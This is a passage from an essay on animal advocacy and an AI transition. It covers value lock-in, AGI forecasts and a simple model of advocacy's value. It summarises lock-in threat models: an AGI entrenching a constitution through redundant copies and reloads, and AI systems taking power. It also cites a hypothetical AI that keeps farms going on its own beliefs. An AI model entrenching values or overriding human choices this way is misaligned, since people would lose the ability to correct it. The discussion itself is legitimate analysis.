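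Old economic interests might survive an AI transition through existing laws. Lizka and West note that American law directs the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. If AI systems continued to enforce such a rule, it could keep farms running after most people had stopped wanting their meat.

### Leaving the reasoning to AI

People can accept an argument for animals and still eat them, but an AI might act on the argument. Ronak Mehta, who agreed completely with the motion in Tremlett's thread, found it implausible that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would consider humans uniquely important among sentient beings.

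In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Dickens (2026) says he once expected developers to aim for "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. He felt fairly confident that this would include the welfare of all sentient beings, but he no longer knows what to think.

People who reason carefully might also resolve the conflict by continuing to eat animals and no longer believing that cruelty to them is wrong. *Which is better for sentient beings* raises this possibility and calls it unlikely, but offers no direct evidence against it. The students who seemed less willing to give up luxuries after reading Singer on charity are a small reason to take it seriously.

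An AI also has to start from some set of values. Eckerström Liedholm cites studies finding that AI systems inherit people's biases against particular species from their training data. A system that removed the inconsistencies from those values might end up caring about pigs as much as dogs, or about dogs as little as pigs. The result would depend on how its makers had taught it to weigh principles against habits.

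### A world too strange to forecast

Dickens objects to much of this way of thinking. He believes that either AI progress will slow down or superintelligence will make the world radically strange, and he sees no plausible future where AI transforms society but factory farms persist. He argues that anyone who expects AI to perfect cultivated meat while today's regulators continue to block it is assuming that AI will only speed up laboratory research. A general intelligence would replace human judgement everywhere, including in regulation and campaigning.

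McKay replied in the comments on her post that she had assumed a more limited AGI because that is where analysis can guide action, and because she does not find such a world completely implausible. She also asked how anyone could reason about worlds to which nothing we now observe applies. These are fair reasons to plan for the more familiar futures, but they do not make those futures more likely.

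Dickens's objection seriously weakens any forecast based on prices, ballot measures or company reputations. We can learn very little about a world without supermarkets from evidence that cage-free pledges work in 2026. Estimates of the income at which meat consumption peaks are no better a guide, because they come from economies where people earn wages and farmers sell to shops.

But the objection also counts against confident optimism that factory farms could not survive superintelligence. This optimism assumes that whoever is in charge will abandon inefficient methods. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* replies that efficiency depends on what people want, and that eating soybeans directly is already more efficient than feeding them to animals. People do preserve wasteful practices when they value them or when someone powerful benefits. A commenter on that piece says, for example,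 that some American ports pay dock workers to do nothing after machines have taken over their jobs.

Who gains power is more likely to still matter after an AI transition, because this cause requires only that somebody, human or machine, still has goals and makes decisions. If technology makes almost everything cheap, decision-makers will have less to lose by helping animals, and their values will matter more. *Animals will be ok if humans are ok* argues that even 1 per cent of extreme abundance would be enough for animals. That may be true, but somebody would have to choose to share it, and to spend it on improving animals' lives instead of, say, creating more wilderness.

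Animals will also still be unable to exert pressure on their own behalf after an AI transition. A pig will have no way to punish those who mistreat it unless someone deliberately gives its interests legal or political force.

Factory farming could therefore end by default, if substitutes replace it as tractors replaced oxen. Moral concern for animals is much less likely to grow by default, because none of the causes that would survive the transition reliably increases it. People might still come to care about animals given enough time, but if values stopped changing soon after the transition, they might never do so. Wild animals would then have the most to lose, because no cheaper product would end their suffering.

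## When concern for animals would have to be secured beforehand

Even if concern for animals does not grow by default after an AI transition, advocates could keep campaigning for it. They would have to succeed before the transition only if values stopped changing during it or soon after. The urgency of the work therefore depends on how long people will still be able to change the values that govern society, as well as on whether past reforms were contingent.

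### What an early reform is worth

In the framework of MacAskill and colleagues, contingency (ΔT / T) is one of three factors. The others are persistence, T, and significance, S, which is the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time. The value attributable to an event is the product of all three:

S × T × (ΔT / T) = S × ΔT.

The total duration cancels out, leaving only the time the event added. A long future therefore makes a campaign more valuable only if it affects whether a cruel practice ends at all.

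Lock-in can give a campaign that kind of influence. In the earlier example of a ban on factory farming, the campaign was responsible for 100 years of the ban if values stayed open, but for all 10,000 if they froze first. The same work would then be worth a hundred times as much.

A reform's significance could change too. If cheap substitutes replace farmed animals, a ban on cages will add almost nothing from then on, however long it lasts. Lizka and West think most animals remaining in a world transformed by AI would be ones people keep for sentimental reasons, above all wildlife. Concern for wild animals, or for sentient beings in general, would be more likely to stay relevant.

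### How values could become fixed

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of values far into the future, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

They define global value lock-in by how much it narrows the range of values that powerful actors might end up with. Many different values are possible beforehand. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Society could still change in other ways. Governments might rise and fall for thousands of years after the question of whether animals matter had in effect been settled.

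MacAskill builds on their work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. It puts that AGI in charge of the country, or designs all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
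3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check whether later versions still have the same goal.

No human institution can do the last of these. American judges disagree about what the framers of their Constitution meant, and MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them. Two rival countries could bind themselves by treaty in a similar way, provided each could inspect the other's AI systems.

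Concentrated power would remove another source of change, since countries have often changed because a rival threatened or outcompeted them. A dictator would also never have to listen to an opposing moral argument. MacAskill thinks rapid AI progress would probably leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest.

Values could also become fixed while several powers remain, if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. MacAskill applies this to space, where whoever first settles an easily defended star system could keep it indefinitely. Lizka and West list whether to take wild animals to other planets among the decisions that advocates might want to prevent, delay or improve.

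Values could become fixed without a dictator or a conquest. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a favourite belief. Makers and parents might each pass on the morality of the day, which would entrench it. Children now seem to start with more concern for animals than adults have, and choosing children's preferences could remove that difference.

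Lock-in can happen in stages. Suppose a world government can secure its power for only ten years, but uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. After ten such steps it would have ruled for more than 10,000 years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

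### Doubts about lock-in

MacAskill is not confident that any of these events will occur. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and a fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation, the more familiar measure, by only about 18 per cent. So on his figures, most of what determines how well the future goes would probably still be open in 2100.

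Hardly anything in the history of civilisation has stayed the same for long, which seems to count against lock-in. MacAskill replies that change can still give way to permanence, as when a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles in a slot. Rulers lost control in the past because they died, made mistakes, faced new inventions or lost wars, and advanced technology might remove all of these causes. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, but it doesn't show that lock-in is near.

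Others who take lock-in seriously have had doubts about the argument for it. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller report of 2022. That report mainly argues that lock-in is feasible and leaves open how likely anyone is to attempt it.

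MacAskill himself once argued that the present era is very unlikely to be especially influential. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replied that MacAskill's definition of influence was ambiguous, and criticised both of his arguments. How special this century is remains an open question among people who broadly agree about why it would matter.

Lock-in also requires people who want it. MacAskill notes that rulers have long tried to wipe out rival beliefs, as Pope Innocent III did with his crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Such rulers would presumably use better tools if they had them. But few have cared about the moral status of animals, so a regime could entrench its own power without settling that question.

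Lizka and West warn that an important agreement could also settle the question by accident. Negotiators might include a guarantee that people may continue their historical practices, thinking it harmless, and so protect livestock farming long after it had lost any purpose.

### An illustrative model

A small model shows how the chance of early lock-in affects the value of advocacy. Let L be the chance of early lock-in, and let p be the chance that, without it, concern for animals would grow enough by default. Let a be the gain from early advocacy if lock-in comes, and b its lasting gain if there is no lock-in and default growth fails. Both are increases in the chance that animals end up with adequate concern. The total gain is

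L·a + (1 − L)(1 − p)·b.

The values below, a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, are invented. Here a is higher than b because a gain in place at lock-in would be safe from later reversals.

| Chance of early lock-in (L) | Gain if p = 0.2 | Gain if p = 0.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.0116 | 0.0074 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 0.0152 | 0.0128 | 16% |

Someone who becomes much more optimistic that concern will grow by default should cut their estimate of what advocacy achieves by three-quarters if lock-in cannot happen, but by only about a third if there is a 30 per cent chance of it. In the second case, advocacy would still produce a gain of 0.006 even if concern were otherwise certain to grow eventually, because values might freeze before it did.

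The result depends heavily on a. Suppose almost nothing advocates do today influences the values that become fixed, so that a is only 0.002. With L at 0.3, raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 now cuts the gain from 0.0062 to 0.0020, or by 68 per cent. An early deadline is therefore a reason to work on animals now only if that work can affect what happens at the deadline.

The model also assumes that lock-in comes before default growth has had any effect. This might be wrong if concern spread quickly during the transition, or if the people in charge fixed a method for reflecting on values instead of the values themselves. Optimism about default growth would then matter in the lock-in case too. And p is very hard to estimate because it concerns the future. Even for the past, Brown thinks nobody can know exactly how Britain would have developed without Clarkson.

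### Past campaigns and the dates in AI forecasts

Successful campaigns have usually taken decades. The starting dates below are partly arbitrary, because Quakers had protested against slavery a century before the London committee met.

| Change | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the British slave trade | London committee, 1787 | Ban, 1807 | 20 |
| End of slavery in most British colonies | London committee, 1787 | Act, 1833 | 46 |
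| End of barren hen cages in the EU | Harrison's *Animal Machines*, 1964 | Ban in force, 2012 | 48 |
| American hens out of cages | California's Proposition 2, 2008 | Almost half the flock, 2026 | 18 so far |

Forecasts for advanced AI vary about as much as these campaigns do. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

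These two dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2050. The forecasts differ partly because the institute uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A campaign that began today and moved as fast as the one against the slave trade would succeed in 2046, just in time for the institute's dates but 14 years after the Metaculus date. A campaign as slow as the one against colonial slavery would miss all of these dates. However, the modern animal movement has already been under way for about sixty years. The arrival of AGI is also a separate event from lock-in. MacAskill expects the important technologies to follow over "years or decades", though rulers could begin to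 entrench themselves earlier.

Lizka and West suggest that advocates discount the later effects of their work, because AI may make it irrelevant. One simple version discounts them by 10 per cent a year. A reform would then keep about 35 per cent of its value if its benefits came after 10 years, 12 per cent after 20 years, and less than 1 per cent after 46 years.

Lewis Bollard, who leads work on farm animals at Coefficient Giving, argued in the comments on their review that this goes too far. He described six possible worlds in 2050. In three of them, McDonald's pledge on cage-free eggs no longer matters, for instance because humans exist only as uploaded minds or because everyone eats cultivated meat. In the other three, the pledge could survive because AI is no more disruptive than the internet, because AGI never arrives, or because people still want cheap, familiar food even though the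 rest of the world has changed radically. He saw no reason to think the first three much more likely.

West replied that companies already use a 40 per cent rise in egg prices as an excuse to drop their pledges, and that upheaval of the whole economy would give them a stronger excuse. He also doubted that a company able to run restaurants without human workers would still find cages the most profitable way to produce eggs. His argument is persuasive about this pledge but applies less well to legal reforms, though these last only if someone can still enforce them.

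Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, says that advocates who think they cannot influence what comes after the transition might reasonably try to help as many animals as possible before it. They would favour projects such as the Shrimp Welfare Project's work with farmers on humane slaughter over lobbying that might take many years. Harris is less optimistic about this option than about the others he considers, because it would make factory farming less likely to end before the transition.

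### Widening the circle first

In 2018 Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, argued that people who want to improve the far future should prioritize widening humanity's moral circle. He compared this with AI alignment, meaning getting an AI to behave as its designers intend. A perfectly aligned AI would still serve designers who might not care at all about some sentient beings.

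Anthis worried mainly that powerful beings would use large numbers of weaker ones, including artificial minds, for labour, experiments or entertainment. He was less concerned about farm animals because he expected technology to make farming them unnecessary. He also thought that widening moral concern could affect a larger range of outcomes than preventing extinction. On an invented scale where the best future is worth 1, an empty one 0 and the worst −1, preventing extinction can change the result from 0 to 1, while widening moral concern could in principle change it from −1 to 1. He gave this difference little weight because a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties.

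His argument that the work was neglected was stronger. He knew of only one organisation in effective altruism explicitly committed to widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future, his own. That has changed, as the March 2026 debate shows, but few people work on it full-time yet.

Anthis conceded that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and found this the strongest objection to his view. The objection is stronger the sooner AGI arrives, because public attitudes usually change slowly. But he thought few people are attached to having a small moral circle in the way they are attached to their religion, so persuading them might not be so hard. This may be true of the views people express, but the reaction against cultivated meat suggests that they resist more when they think someone wants to change what they eat.

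### Shaping AI and its rules now

A quicker approach is to influence the people and documents that determine how AI systems behave. *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* announces a team for this purpose at Anima International, an animal protection organisation better known for its campaigns against cages. It predicts that the values of AI systems will matter little if AI remains a tool, matter more if it advises decision-makers, and be decisive if it replaces them. The last chance to influence those values may come when AI systems take over the training of their successors.

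The organisation plans to intervene at several stages of development:

- **Training data.** Companies now select the text they train on, so a few accurate documents could count for more than a flood of propaganda. Wikipedia is an important source, and volunteers are improving its articles on animal welfare.
- **Benchmarks.** Developers advertise their scores on standard tests. A respected test of how a model treats animals might persuade them to work on it, if it measured something widely popular, such as preventing cruelty, rather than support for veganism.
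- **Constitutions.** Some developers write down the values their models should follow and use another AI to grade the models against them. A sentence about animals in such a document could affect a great deal of training.
- **Regulation.** Anima International says it led a successful effort to include animal welfare in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The effect will depend on rules that officials have yet to write.

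Singleton (2025), in *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in*, makes a similar argument about economic institutions. She distinguishes steering, which means shaping a new system while people are still designing it, from adapting, which means seeking reforms once it is in place. In her view, industrial capitalism took shape without regard for animals, and advocates have been adapting ever since. She proposes looking for things likely to outlast the transition, such as long-term trade agreements and whatever measures of progress might replace GDP.

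She does not assume that a new system would be kinder to animals. She found that writers on degrowth, which rejects constant economic expansion, rarely consider animals except as resources for people. For example, a movement for local food could end up supporting intensive chicken farms.

These projects can move much faster than public opinion, which makes them attractive if time is short, but it is less clear that their effects would last. Lizka and West note that future developers may train their systems by quite different methods and discard today's constitutions. Competition might also matter more than values, as it did when farmers adopted cages, because an AI that spends resources on animals might lose out to one that doesn't. Harris adds that clumsy lobbying could alienate AI researchers, or produce models so insistent about animals that the public turns against them.

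### Flexible capacity and open choices

Lizka and West conclude that animal advocates should not yet change course radically. They don't support spending heavily on projects for a world they cannot picture. They also reject the argument that enormous stakes justify a tiny chance of success, since such projects could just as easily do harm. They favour resources that would be useful in many futures, including research, money, people who understand AI, and good relations with the companies that build it.

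Flexible capacity lets advocates wait until they know more, but they might wait too long. If lock-in happens gradually, there may be no clear signal that it is time to spend the money. A movement that had kept its reserves for that moment would then have neither won reforms nor changed anyone's values. To reduce this risk, Lizka and West recommend that somebody watch for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

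Another strategy is to make lock-in less likely, so that later and perhaps wiser generations can decide. 80,000 Hours has used this reasoning to argue for preventing human extinction even if the future looks doubtful. MacAskill suggests a related reason, that moral progress may need new minds whose makers have not imposed their own views on them too heavily. Tremlett's preference for AI that defers to people also fits this strategy.

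Anthis replied to 80,000 Hours that keeping options open also keeps bad options open. This helps only if people are likely to choose well, so the argument for doing so relies on an optimism it was supposed not to need.

The same letters make his point exact. Let q be the chance that early lock-in would fix adequate concern for animals. Leaving advocacy aside, the overall chance of a good outcome is

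L·q + (1 − L)·p,

so reducing L by some amount improves that chance by the same amount multiplied by (p − q). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, lowering the chance of lock-in from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points. With p = 0.2, it lowers that chance by one point. Delay is therefore most valuable to people who expect concern for animals to grow by default. Someone who expects it to stagnate should care more about q, the values in force when lock-in comes. In practice delay would also give advocates longer to work, which makes it somewhat better than this calculation implies.

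### The danger of fixing a poor standard

Advocates who secure something before lock-in could secure the wrong thing. Lizka and West imagine that animal farming is about to disappear because it is no longer profitable, and that an AI has learned particular beliefs about what is good for farm animals. The AI might then keep farms going to give animals lives it considers good, when without those beliefs the farms would have disappeared.

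In 2012, American campaigners backed a federal bill for enriched cages that could have had a milder effect of this kind. But cages wear out, and a later Congress could have changed the law. A rule that an AGI enforced indefinitely would offer neither opportunity for change.

In the model, such a mistake means that *a* is below zero. With *a* at −0.01, and the chance of lock-in at 0.3 and *b* at 0.01 as before, advocacy does some good overall if *p* is 0.2 (a gain of 0.0026) but does harm if *p* is 0.8 (a loss of 0.0016). People who expect concern to grow by default therefore have more reason to be careful about what they ask for, because they have more to lose from a mistake.

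For this reason Lizka and West prefer to give AI systems general values rather than specific rules, such as how to house hens. A general principle can outlast the circumstances it was written in. Brambell's principles still influenced European rules more than thirty years after his report. But cages had spread in the meantime, so a general principle may achieve little until somebody turns it into a rule.

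General values also have to come from somewhere, and Anima International admits that animal advocates disagree on basic questions, such as whether to treat farmed animals well or end animal farming, and whether to intervene in nature to reduce suffering or leave wild animals alone. Until now, advocates have had too little power for most of these disagreements to matter.

Uncertainty about which beings can suffer is another reason to avoid detailed rules. A list of protected species drawn up today might leave out insects, and would almost certainly leave out any artificial minds that turn out to be sentient. A duty to protect any being that can suffer, and to keep investigating which beings can, could take account of later discoveries. But this duty would be vaguer than a list, so a government or an AI that found it inconvenient could more easily explain it away.
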